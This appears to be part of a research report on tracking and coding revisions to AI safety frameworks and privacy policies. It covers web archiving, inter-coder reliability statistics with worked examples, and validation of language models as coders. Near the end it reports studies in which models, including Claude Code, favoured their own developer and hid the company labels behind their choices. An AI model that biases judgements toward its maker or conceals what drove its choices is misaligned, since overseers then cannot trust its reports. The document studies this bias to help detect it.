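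The coders agreed on 92.8% of the edits, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the task was fairly easy because most edits were additions and often came in groups. For example, a new section on data collection adds several sentences in a row on the same topic. Agreement will probably be lower when coders have to decide whether a framework commitment became weaker.

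Tao and colleagues did not label the direction of edits, but some of the edits they describe are clear enough to test by asking what conduct each version permits.

| Edit | Effect on the company's duty |
|---|---|
| Mistral changed "best practices" for filtering out personal data to "good practices" | Looser |
| OpenAI added "only" to a sentence about when personal information may be stored | Tighter |
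| OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, then restored it | Tighter, then looser |
| OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law" | Unclear |

The last edit extends a section to more places but removes the name of the law that applies, much as some developers have replaced precise thresholds with general ones. The third edit would not appear in a comparison of the first and last versions, so researchers who want to know how a developer behaved between those versions have to compare every consecutive pair.

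Providers often updated their policies when they launched products, but took longer to respond to regulators. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data a month later. After Irish regulators took X to court in August 2024 over the use of personal data to train Grok, xAI took nearly three months to add a section on Europe. Tao and colleagues treat these as correlations in time, not proof of cause. With so few companies, it would be hard to rule out other explanations for any particular edit.

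Companies also often move text into other documents. In February 2025, xAI moved its description of European privacy rights into a separate addendum, and Mistral moved its definitions into a data processing agreement.

A count of vague words can be misleading. *Terms of (Ab)Use* cites the research on the 11 providers as evidence that privacy policies became vaguer over time. The average number of vague words rose from about 200 to about 300 by 2025, but the policies also got longer, and the share of sentences containing at least one vague word fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. Anyone who counts "may" and "where appropriate" in a framework should report both the number of vague words and the share of sentences containing them and, as with the obligation ladder, check what the words apply to.

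*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to match 447 English documents from the European Commission's archive of platform terms to a list of categories. The documents came from 31 large online services, and the Commission uses the same categories for platforms' reports of their moderation decisions. The list provides a fixed outside standard for classifying topics, but it doesn't measure strictness. The researchers did not compare overall rates between individual platforms because TikTok Shop had 47 documents and Meta AI had only one. Studies of AI safety frameworks face a milder version of this imbalance, since Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework and several developers have published only one.

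### Archives that capture each version

Researchers who rely on the Wayback Machine can study only the pages it happened to save. Zhu obtained fourteen files from the Internet Archive but could not retrieve three known framework versions. A dedicated archive avoids this problem because its maintainers choose the documents in advance and check them on a schedule.

Open Terms Archive is a public project that records changes to the terms of online services. For each document, contributors specify a web address and the part of the page that contains the terms. The software regularly downloads the page, saves the original, extracts the relevant text, and records a new version if that text has changed. Saving the original lets contributors correct a faulty extraction later without losing the version.

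The project's collection on generative AI began on 11 November 2025. It covers 56 documents from 12 services, which a server in Bremen, Germany, checks twice a day. The collection is meant to show how providers regulate the use of their products, not to record safety frameworks, but the same method could track those too. Checking twice a day would probably have caught both Meta's original version 1.1 and the file that replaced it under the same label.

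The Platform Governance Archive, run by a research group at the University of Bremen, uses data from this collection. It curates the policies of major social media platforms and generative AI services so that researchers can follow them over many years. Automated capture still needs human work, and Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to restore documents it can no longer track, which can happen when a company redesigns its website.

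The location of the server that captures a page can also affect the text. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and some websites show different pages to visitors from different countries. An archive should therefore record where it made each capture, particularly for companion documents that a developer wrote for one jurisdiction.

Researchers can also use these archives to study how companies announce changes. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) is a preliminary attempt to classify the notices platforms give when they update their policies. These notices are often minimal, late or missing. The approach is similar to Zhu's classification of revision accounts. Despite such projects, *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on privacy documents, lists datasets that follow documents over time as an open need.

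### A changed page around an unchanged framework

Frequent monitoring produces false alarms when the software captures more than the document. On 11 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework since its capture of 21 July. The only difference it recorded was one modified sentence out of eight.

The modified "sentence" was a fragment of page information followed by the titles of articles that OpenAI's website recommends under "Keep reading". The framework was unchanged, but a new article about cybersecurity had appeared at the top of the list and one about an AI system called GPT-Red had dropped off the bottom.

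The service rated the change as low severity, but wrongly reported in its summary that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece", as though OpenAI had given cybersecurity more prominence in its policy. A reader who saw only the summary could have recorded a change of emphasis. Someone counting sentences would have concluded that an eighth of the document had changed.

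Several of the methods described above might have prevented the error. One is removing boilerplate, though whether this works depends on how the website is built. Tao and colleagues removed elements such as the page footer, but a list of recommended articles may lie outside the footer. Specifying which part of the page contains the document, as Open Terms Archive does, is more reliable until the site's layout changes.

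Amos and colleagues excluded landing pages from their definition of a policy. That rule would probably have helped most, because the eight-sentence page was probably a landing page. Their 95% similarity rule would have been less useful, since new links could easily make up more than 5% of such a short page, while a weakened promise would make up less than 5% of a long framework.

A monitor that watches an introductory page can also miss real revisions. If the framework is in a linked PDF and the developer replaces that file, the page's text may not change. Coders should track the file's address as well as the page that links to it.

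### What carries over to safety frameworks

The methods for archiving privacy policies and consumer contracts can be applied almost unchanged to AI safety frameworks. There are few enough developers that checking for new versions daily takes little work. Starting early matters because nobody can capture a file after the developer has replaced it.

Safety framework files need cleaning too, but there are few enough to check more carefully than privacy policies. Amos and colleagues needed a classifier because nobody could read a million pages. At the classifier's measured accuracy, roughly 22,000 pages in their dataset would not be privacy policies, which would barely affect a median. Zhu's corpus has 43 framework files, and one wrong file could spoil the comparisons with the versions before and after it. A person should open every file, check that it is the complete document, and compare the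 extracted text with the original.

Fixed term lists work best for finding passages. Searching for "external", "third party" and "independent" can help coders find promises about outside testing that they might have overlooked, provided the list includes old and new names for the same thing. Amos and colleagues checked 100 matches for each of their terms, and 27 of the matches for "Twitter" did not concern tracking. Framework coders can read every match, so they don't need to use word counts to measure what a developer promises.

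The statistical methods transfer least well. The GDPR affected thousands of websites at once, so Amos and colleagues could see a clear peak and compare policies that used its vocabulary with those that did not. Zhu has only eight version pairs with a revision account, three from before California's law took effect and five from after. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from the difference between the two groups.

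Safety frameworks are also less alike than privacy policies. Privacy laws require companies to cover many of the same topics, and some companies seem to copy one another. Tao and colleagues found clauses about user feedback in xAI's and Alibaba's policies that closely resembled Anthropic's. Researchers can give such clauses the same code and meaningfully count how many companies have adopted them. Safety frameworks share topics but set different thresholds, so researchers can sort commitments using a common list of topics, but they still have to read each changed clause in the context of its own framework to decide whether it became stricter.

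## Measuring agreement between coders

Two people who apply the same codebook to the same pair of clauses may label them differently, so researchers compare the labels of coders who worked separately. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three properties that comparing labels can test. Stability means one coder gives the same labels a second time. Replicability means different coders who use the same written rules and work separately give the same labels. Accuracy means the labels match a trusted standard. Nobody has a trusted standard for changes to safety frameworks, so replicability is the best test available.

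Coders can also agree and all be wrong. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio compare such coders to witnesses who share a prejudice.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of units to which two coders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. Coders who guess evenly between two labels will agree half the time, and among three labels a third of the time. If one of two labels fits 95% of the units, coders who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Raw agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

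Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved. It estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each label. If one coder labels 60% of changes as loosenings and the other 55%, they would both choose "loosening" by chance on 33% of changes.

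Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the coders' labels were pooled and assigned to the units at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate alpha for any number of coders, even when some labels are missing. In one of its examples, two observers agree on six out of ten yes-or-no judgements, yet alpha is only 0.095.

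Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha over kappa. If one coder uses "loosening" far more often than the other, kappa's estimate of chance agreement falls, so kappa can rise because of a difference that is evidence of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds, because they see kappa as estimating chance agreement between the two coders who did the work, and alpha as estimating it between any two coders. Alpha suits a codebook better, since a codebook is meant for other coders to use too.

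Krippendorff also proposed the usual cut-offs. Researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs are conventions, and an alpha calculated from a sample is uncertain. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example with an alpha of 0.76 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 1% chance that the true value is below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it is below 0.80.

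### A worked example

Suppose two coders label the same 40 differences between two versions of a framework.

| | B: loosening | B: neutral | B: tightening | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loosening | 20 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| A: neutral | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| A: tightening | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total for B | 22 | 10 | 8 | 40 |

The coders agree on 33 of the 40 differences, so raw agreement is 82.5%. Alpha takes four steps:

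1. The coders disagree on 7 of 40 differences, so Do = 0.175.
2. Together they assigned 80 labels: 46 loosening, 18 neutral and 16 tightening.
3. Two labels drawn at random from this pool match with probability (46 × 45 + 18 × 17 + 16 × 15) / (80 × 79) = 0.414, so De = 0.586.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.175 / 0.586 = 0.70.

Kappa is also 0.70, because the two coders use the labels in similar proportions.

This calculation treats every disagreement as equally serious. But neutral lies between loosening and tightening, so confusing those two is worse than confusing either with neutral. Weighted kappa and the weighted forms of alpha account for this by giving each pair of labels a distance. If neighbouring labels are one step apart and opposite labels two, and the distances are squared, alpha rises to 0.81. Krippendorff's ordinal version, which bases the distances on how often coders used each label,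 gives 0.77. Both are above 0.70 because six of the seven disagreements are between neighbouring labels.

The choice of distances between labels can have a much larger effect. Hayes and Krippendorff's 0.76 is an ordinal alpha for five observers who rated election coverage on a four-point scale. Treating the points as unordered categories lowers alpha to 0.48 for the same ratings. Artstein and Poesio warn that results are hard to interpret because different distances produce different values from the same data. In the worked example, the choice determines whether the coders pass the 0.80 cut-off, so researchers should set the distances before they see any labels. Some labels have no natural distance between them. For example, a relocated commitment is not obviously closer to a weakened one than to a removed one.

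### How 93% agreement can give an alpha of 0.43

Three repeat codings of all 710 commitments produced 249 rows on which at least one repeat coder disagreed with an existing label. Zhu re-examined these rows, and new coders then labelled them without seeing any earlier labels. In 93% of the rows, the new labels matched Zhu's on whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43.

Zhu explains that chance agreement is high because 93% of these rows are material. The counts below are a reconstruction, not Zhu's, but they reproduce all three figures.

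| | New coding: material | New coding: not material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: material | 223 | 9 | 232 |
| Zhu: not material | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 232 | 17 | 249 |

The observed disagreement is 18 / 249, or 0.072. The pool contains 464 "material" labels and 34 "not material" ones, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 0.127. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.072 / 0.127, or 0.43. If half the labels had been "not material", the same 18 disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.86.

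Critics see this as a fault in the statistic. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016) describes a paradox of "high agreement, but low α" and argues that alpha gets the relationship between guessing and difficulty backwards, since its estimate of chance agreement is lower for harder tasks. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which kappa and alpha poorly approximated coders' true reliability. It attributes this to both statistics' assumption that coders label at random as much as possible.

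In Zhu's case, though, the low alpha reflects a real problem. In the reconstruction, at least one side chose "not material" in 26 rows, but both sides chose it in only 8 of those. The coders agreed on most rows because most rows were material, but they could not reliably pick out the exceptions. A study should publish the full table of labels along with alpha so that readers can see which label causes the disagreement.

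The 0.43 is also not an estimate of the codebook's general reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend testing reliability on a random sample, but Zhu's 249 rows were included because coders had disagreed about them. About 68% of all 710 rows are material, so if the new coders had also agreed with Zhu on the other 461, the same 18 disagreements would have given an alpha of about 0.94.

### Four kinds of agreement

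Coders who compare two versions decide in sequence what the units are, which passages match, whether each change is material, and in which direction it goes. They can disagree at any stage. A high alpha for direction is weak evidence of overall agreement if someone else chose the units and matched the passages for them.

| Decision | Zhu | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What are the units? | Not tested; all coders used one list | Not tested; a program split the text |
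| What matches what? | Tested only as part of the outcome code | Not tested; a program paired the sentences |
| Is the change material? | Tested | Not coded |
| Which direction? | Tested only as part of the outcome code | Not coded |

Tao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.92 for agreement on the topic of each edit to privacy policies. Zhu also cites the AI Policy Watchtower, which the nonprofit Midas Project runs to monitor AI companies' policy documents. The Watchtower reports no reliability figures.

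Krippendorff offers a version of alpha that tests agreement on units. Coders mark the relevant stretches of a text, and the statistic compares the lengths of the marked and unmarked stretches. For frameworks, this would show whether coders agree on which text contains commitments, but not whether they divide that text in the same way. The counts of five and ten for Anthropic's noncompliance paragraph came from dividing the same text differently, so researchers should also compare the boundaries.

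To test whether coders match sentences consistently, each coder could record the number of the sentence they chose as the counterpart in the later version, or "none". A framework contains hundreds of sentences, so two coders would rarely pick the same one by chance. Raw agreement would therefore be informative for every answer except "none".

Zhu's outcome code combines two judgments, whether a commitment has a counterpart in the new version and in which direction it changed. Coders who split between "removed" and "weakened" disagree about whether a counterpart exists, while coders who split between "strengthened" and "weakened" disagree about direction. Coders can also choose the same outcome after matching a commitment to different passages. For example, two coders might both label Anthropic's old "4x Effective Compute" trigger as weakened, although one matched it to the schedule for Risk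 Reports and the other to the clause on significantly more capable models. A codebook should report agreement on direction only for commitments that both coders matched to the same passage.

### Zhu's results by variable

Zhu reports alpha for materiality, outcome and announcement status. Announcement status records whether, in its own account, the developer announced a change, partially announced it or left it out. Every coder except Zhu was a language model.

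| Comparison | Rows | Materiality | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat codings with one another | 710 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Three repeat codings with the final codes | 710 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind recoding of disputed rows | 249 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| First additional coder with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Second additional coder with the final codes | 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
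| Additional coders with each other | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The announcement column covers only rows where coders had a real choice among the three labels. Across all 710 rows, the repeat codings agreed at 0.86, but that figure includes unchanged commitments, where there was nothing to announce, and xAI's revisions, for which no account exists. Zhu recommends giving more weight to the lower figures.

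Agreement on materiality and outcome is high in both the full set and the sample of 50. The task probably accounts for some of this agreement, because the coders received the list of commitments and about a quarter of its rows are additions, which need no comparison with an older text.

Announcement status is much less reliable, with estimates below 0.667 for both additional coders. These estimates are imprecise because only 33 of the 50 units involved the three-way choice. Their 95% intervals run from 0.30 to 0.82 and from 0.34 to 0.81, so the data are consistent with anything from very poor to good reliability. Halving the width of those intervals would take about four times as many units.

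Nearly all these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. When Zhu merged the labels to record only whether the account mentioned the change at all, the first additional coder's raw agreement with the final codes rose from 76% to 94%. Alpha rose only from 0.59 to 0.64, because having fewer labels, one of them rare, also raised chance agreement.

Disagreement between coders also affected the findings. In the 50-unit sample, Zhu coded 85% of changes as loosening a commitment, while the two additional coders put the share at 78% and 77%. All three found that a clear majority of changes were loosenings.

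### How many codes changed

The first pass labelled all 710 rows. Zhu then examined 244 of them individually. Of the other 466, Zhu checked 45, changed one, and accepted the rest. The repeat codings and the blind recoding later led to many more corrections.

| Stage | Rows examined | Materiality changes | Outcome changes | Announcement changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adjudication | 244 | Not reported | 4 | 56 |
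| Re-examination and review of the blind recoding | 249 | 19 | 43 | 125 |

The spot check was weak evidence that the accepted rows were correct. One error in 45 is compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. Zhu had also accepted the original labels for Anthropic's security audits and compute trigger and for Microsoft's review interval, and later changed all three.

The share of traced changes that loosened a commitment fell only from 77% to 75%, and the share of changes missing from developers' accounts under the strict reading fell from 67% to 64%. Under the lenient reading, which counts a change as missing only if the account does not mention even its general subject, the share fell from 53% to 30%. Most of that drop came from rows that Zhu moved from "silent" to "partially announced", so the lenient figure depends heavily on what coders count as a mention.

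These corrections also inflate one of the reliability figures. Before the re-examination, the repeat codings agreed with Zhu's announcement codes at 0.69 to 0.71 across all rows. Afterwards, they agreed at 0.84 to 0.85. But Zhu had used the repeat codings to choose which rows to reconsider, and had often adopted their reading, so the earlier figure is the better measure of how closely separate coders reproduced Zhu's judgements.

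Zhu says the most consequential limitation is that "no human coded independently of the author". Zhu also wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Zhu acknowledges that the adjudication steps test consistency with the codebook, not independence from the hypothesis. Zhu defends the first adjudication on the grounds that its corrections went against the strict finding, but the published counts do not seem to show this. Of the 56 changes to announcement codes, 46 went from "silent" to "partially announced", which leaves the strict figure the same, and 8 went from "announced" to "partially announced", which raises it.

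### A test with trained human coders

The Manifesto Project, a large study of party manifestos, has had nearly all of them coded only once, by one person. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to code sample manifestos supplied by the project. They compared the coders with one another to measure reliability, and with the project's published "gold standard" codes to measure accuracy.

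They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme than the project's 56 categories. They also estimated how often coders mistook each category for each of the others, and how these errors affected the project's widely used left-right scale.

McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, defend the project's estimates of party positions as robust and valid in many applications. They argue that one of two existing assessments of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. Random errors in coding single sentences can partly cancel out in a total for a whole manifesto, but not in the record of a single promise.

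Systematic errors do not cancel out in totals, and alpha can miss them if all the coders make the same ones. Suppose 100 changes are truly loosenings and 100 are truly neutral. If coders label 10 of the neutral changes as loosenings but only 2 of the loosenings as neutral, they will report 108 loosenings. A table of errors like the one Mikhaylov and colleagues built would reveal the bias, but it requires reference labels to compare against. Framework researchers could make a small set by having a panel agree on the labels for a single version pair and write down its reasons.

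### Ways to improve the coding

Training is the usual remedy for disagreement between coders. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) describes a handbook that tells the Manifesto Project's coders how to choose documents, identify units and apply the categories, and includes a reliability test for training. A handbook for scoring framework changes could use disputed clauses, such as DeepMind's deleted "e.g. 2x", as exercises. However, Krippendorff warns that undocumented training and discussion among coders can inflate agreement, because the coders come to share an understanding that isn't in the written rules. A newcomer with only the codebook would then get different results.

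Revising the rules until agreement looks good enough is also risky. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, show that when researchers do this and then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, their estimates can be severely biased. It is safer to develop the rules on some version pairs, then measure agreement on others without changing the rules further. Zhu's repeat codings covered the same documents that had prompted the codebook revisions.

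Someone other than the codebook's author should settle disputes between coders. This adjudicator should see the competing labels without knowing who chose them, and should also review some rows on which all coders agreed, since coders can make the same mistake. The study should report the level of agreement before adjudication as well as the final labels.

Researchers can also hide information that might influence the coders. A coder who expects one company, or every company, to weaken its promises may score doubtful changes as weakening. In Zhu's blind recoding, the coders could not see the earlier labels, but they had the documents and the developer's account, so they knew the company and the order of the versions.

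A researcher could hide which version is newer by randomly labeling the two passages "X" and "Y" and asking the coder which one permits conduct that the other forbids. The coder can answer without knowing the order. If a promise appears only in X, the coder would mark it "present only in X", and the researcher would later use the order to record it as a removal or an addition.

Hiding the developer's identity from coders is hard. Even if "Anthropic" is replaced with "the developer", terms such as "ASL-3" and "Critical Capability Level" identify the company to anyone who knows the field. Replacing those terms too might remove meaning that the coder needs. Researchers could ask coders to guess the developer and which version came first after they label each clause, then check whether the labels differ when the guesses are right.

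Coders need to label announcement status in a separate stage, because the developer's account usually reveals the company and the order of the versions. If coders finish labelling direction before they read the account, a developer's description of a change as a "clarification" cannot influence that label.

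## Using language models as coders

At ten minutes each, coding Zhu's 710 commitments once would take one person about three weeks of full-time work. A language model can code them far faster and repeat the coding as many times as the researcher wants. The researcher then has to find out where the model's labels are wrong, and most of the steps in Zhu's procedure are for finding these errors.

### Zhu's procedure

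All the models Zhu used belong to the Claude family, which Anthropic develops.

| Stage | Coder | Rows | Material the coder worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | Claude Fable 5.1 | 710 | Both versions, a list of candidate sentences, the revision account and the first codebook |
| Adjudication | Zhu | 244 | The passages, the account and the revised codebook |
| Three repeat runs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 710 each | The list of commitments without labels, and the revised codebook |
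| Re-examination | Zhu | 249 | Both texts, the account, the codebook and four extra rules of interpretation |
| Blind recoding | New instances of Claude Fable 5.1 | 249 | The documents, the account and the extra rules, but no earlier labels |
| Additional coders | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | A sample of units, the codebook and the accounts |

In the first pass, the codebook was the model's only instruction. This is a useful test of the codebook, because human teams often settle hard cases in conversation and never write down the answers. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a political science codebook on credit-claiming for which independent coders, working from the released document, reached an alpha of only about 0.43. A model also has only the document, so gaps in the rules show up early, as with the six questions that led Zhu to revise the codebook.

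For each row, the model had to copy the relevant text from both versions, give a reason for its label, and rate its confidence. If it judged a change material, it also had to quote the developer's account or record that it had found nothing relevant there. Zhu checked all 2,130 quoted fields against the stored documents, which catches invented quotations but not misreadings of accurately quoted text.

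The model graded its confidence as high on 271 rows, medium on 319 and low on 120. Zhu reviewed every low-confidence row that the model had labelled material, along with the rows affected by the new rules and the 50 rows in the sample for additional coders. But some errors were outside the low-confidence rows. Zhu later corrected the model's labels for Anthropic's security audits, Anthropic's compute trigger and Microsoft's review interval. The model must have graded all three medium or high, because every low-confidence material row had already gone to review.

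Many of Zhu's notes on the reviewed rows begin with "Agree", which suggests that Zhu could see the model's label while judging the row and may have been inclined to accept it. An adjudicator can guard against this by recording a label before looking at the model's. The blind recoding worked in a similar way. The new labels differed from Zhu's on 92 of the 249 rows, and Zhu relabeled 37 of those rows after rereading the texts.

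### Consistency and correctness

Repeat runs test whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. If two runs give different answers, at least one is wrong or the rules allow more than one answer.

If a model miscodes one row in ten at random, three runs will mostly err on different rows, so comparing them exposes most of the errors. But if it misapplies a single rule that governs a tenth of the rows, all three runs will make the same errors and agree perfectly. Something like this happened with the label "partially announced", which Zhu's three runs used similarly to one another but far more widely than Zhu had. Their agreement showed that the difference was systematic, but not whose reading was right.

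Another model can expose a shared misreading if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

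*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Using OpenAI or Google models as coders would have strengthened Zhu's checks, but those models would not have been fully independent of the Claude coders.

But models don't always agree with each other. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.23 on the same features for which human coders reached 0.57. Zhu's coders agreed far more closely on whether and how commitments changed, which is some evidence that the rules for coding those changes are clear, though the evidence would be stronger if the coders had been less closely related.

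Shared errors also limit the common practice of saving human effort by sending experts only the cases on which models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies this practice to revising codebooks. It directs experts to rows where a rule is probably unclear, but they never see a row that every model gets wrong in the same way. Zhu instead re-examined every row on which at least one repeat run disagreed with the existing label. This method also catches rows where all three runs agreed with one another against Zhu, but it misses rows where the runs repeated an error in Zhu's labels.

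### Whether Claude favoured Anthropic

Anthropic's revisions account for 117 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in Zhu's data. Claude models therefore helped judge whether Anthropic, their developer, had weakened its commitments. Zhu did not test whether this affected the labels, and used no other company's models for comparison.

Zhu recalculated the results leaving out one developer at a time. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the share of loosenings from 75% to 67%, because 88% of Anthropic's changes were labelled as loosenings. The coders were evidently willing to give Anthropic's changes that label. But this calculation removes the rows that a biased coder would have affected, so it doesn't show how another coder would have labelled them.

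There is evidence of such a bias in other tasks. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Anthropic's models discussed Anthropic's controversies more favourably than the other results would predict, by 0.047 on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Models from xAI, DeepSeek and OpenAI also favoured their developers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not.

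Finke and Casper also used models to score the answers and found no favouritism in the scoring. This is only partly reassuring for framework coding, because the judges were not told which company's model had written each answer, whereas a model coding a framework can see which company wrote it.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that could see a company label. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose from sets of four answers that a single model had written but that were randomly labelled with the names of different models. An unbiased grader would pick each name 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled as GPT-4o in 26%. Its messages to the user never mentioned the labels, so the written reasons in a coding sheet might not reveal this kind of bias either.

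On a set of general questions, the bias disappeared when the researchers told Claude Code to load only the columns it needed for a fair assessment. OpenAI's Codex remained biased until they told it exactly which columns to load. Framework coders could likewise be shown only the two passages and the codebook, although the developer's terminology would still reveal who wrote them.

A better test would have models from several companies code the same changes. Suppose Claude labels 80% of Anthropic's changes as loosenings and a Google model labels 90%, while for all other developers' changes the figures are 70% and 72%. The gap between the models is 10 points for Anthropic and 2 points for the other developers. A difference in general strictness would affect both gaps, so the extra 8 points suggest that one of the models treats Anthropic differently. Comparing both models with human labels on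 some of Anthropic's changes would show which one.

Researchers could also tell the model that it is a different model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used a single line to tell each model, truthfully or falsely, which model it was. The models preferred the company that matched the identity they were given. If Claude labelled Anthropic's clauses differently when told it was a Google model, the difference could not come from the clauses.

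### How well models apply a codebook

Two papers from 2023 influenced later research. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT could label text more accurately than crowd workers. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching found that accuracy varied by task, and concluded that researchers must check a model's labels against human labels for each new concept.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether small open models follow a codebook's definitions or rely on the usual meanings of the label names. They used codebooks for protests, political violence and party manifestos. Accuracy fell when they swapped the label names so that each one had another label's definition, although a model that followed the definitions would have been unaffected. In one error, a model labelled support for education spending as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from the welfare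 category.

Those models had at most 12 billion parameters, and current ones are far more capable. The swapped-label test is still worth running, because framework codebooks also give ordinary words special meanings. Zhu's label "weakened" covers any commitment that became looser in one respect, even if it became stricter in three others. A model that relied on the everyday meaning would label some of those commitments "strengthened". Researchers can replace the label names with "code 1", "code 2" and so on, then check whether the model still sorts the commitments the same way.

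More recent tests give mixed results. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared how well language models and older software found contradictions within ten privacy policies. The older software found five contradictions, all in one policy, and every language model setup did better. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and almost as accurately as a senior researcher. But overall agreement was so low that the researchers considered neither the human nor the model labels reliable enough to train a classifier.

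Even fairly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The risk was greatest when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and it was no lower for tasks on which human coders agreed more.

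Baumann and colleagues also showed that a researcher could deliberately produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A researcher can rule this out by fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

One result in Zhu's data was fragile. Under the labels from the first adjudication, narrative and itemised revision accounts differed significantly on a simple test in how many changes they left out (p = 0.041). After the later corrections, the difference was no longer significant on the same test (p = 0.10). Zhu had warned that this test overstates precision, and the main test was not significant with either set of labels. The overall share of loosenings barely changed, and it was nowhere near a threshold that a few dozen corrections could cross.

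### Errors in comparing versions

Language models can miss text that was removed between versions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 70%. When the researchers instead added lines to poems, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% at finding them. The researchers' explanation is that a deletion leaves nothing in the later text for the model to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder greatly improved the scores.

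These models were from early 2025, so their scores don't show how well Claude Fable 5.1 performs. But a later model, GPT-5.1, also had trouble with omissions when *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had it review lists of acceptable answers. It reliably noticed items that did not belong, but on lists for which the complete answer was known, it flagged missing items hardly more often than it raised false alarms.

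Two versions of a framework are harder to compare when the developer has reorganised the text. If the order is unchanged, a coder can check 100 passages against their counterparts in 100 steps. If the passages have been shuffled, the coder may have to compare each one with every passage in the other version, which takes up to 10,000 steps. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ten tasks whose difficulty grows at least with the square of the text's length, including finding unmatched passages in two shuffled texts. The model's average score on these tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.51 as the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On tasks that need only a single pass through the text, its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79.

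Zhu's procedure avoids much of this difficulty because the model looks up each promise from a list and does not have to notice omissions unprompted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports that an automated search for better prompts also arrived at checking items one by one. With this approach, however, nobody looks for promises that the list omits.

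Poor text extraction can also hide real removals or create false ones. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) found that models' ability to detect deleted lines is highly sensitive to broken words. Microsoft's first framework file had "thresh" in place of "threshold", so coders should clean the text before giving it to a model.

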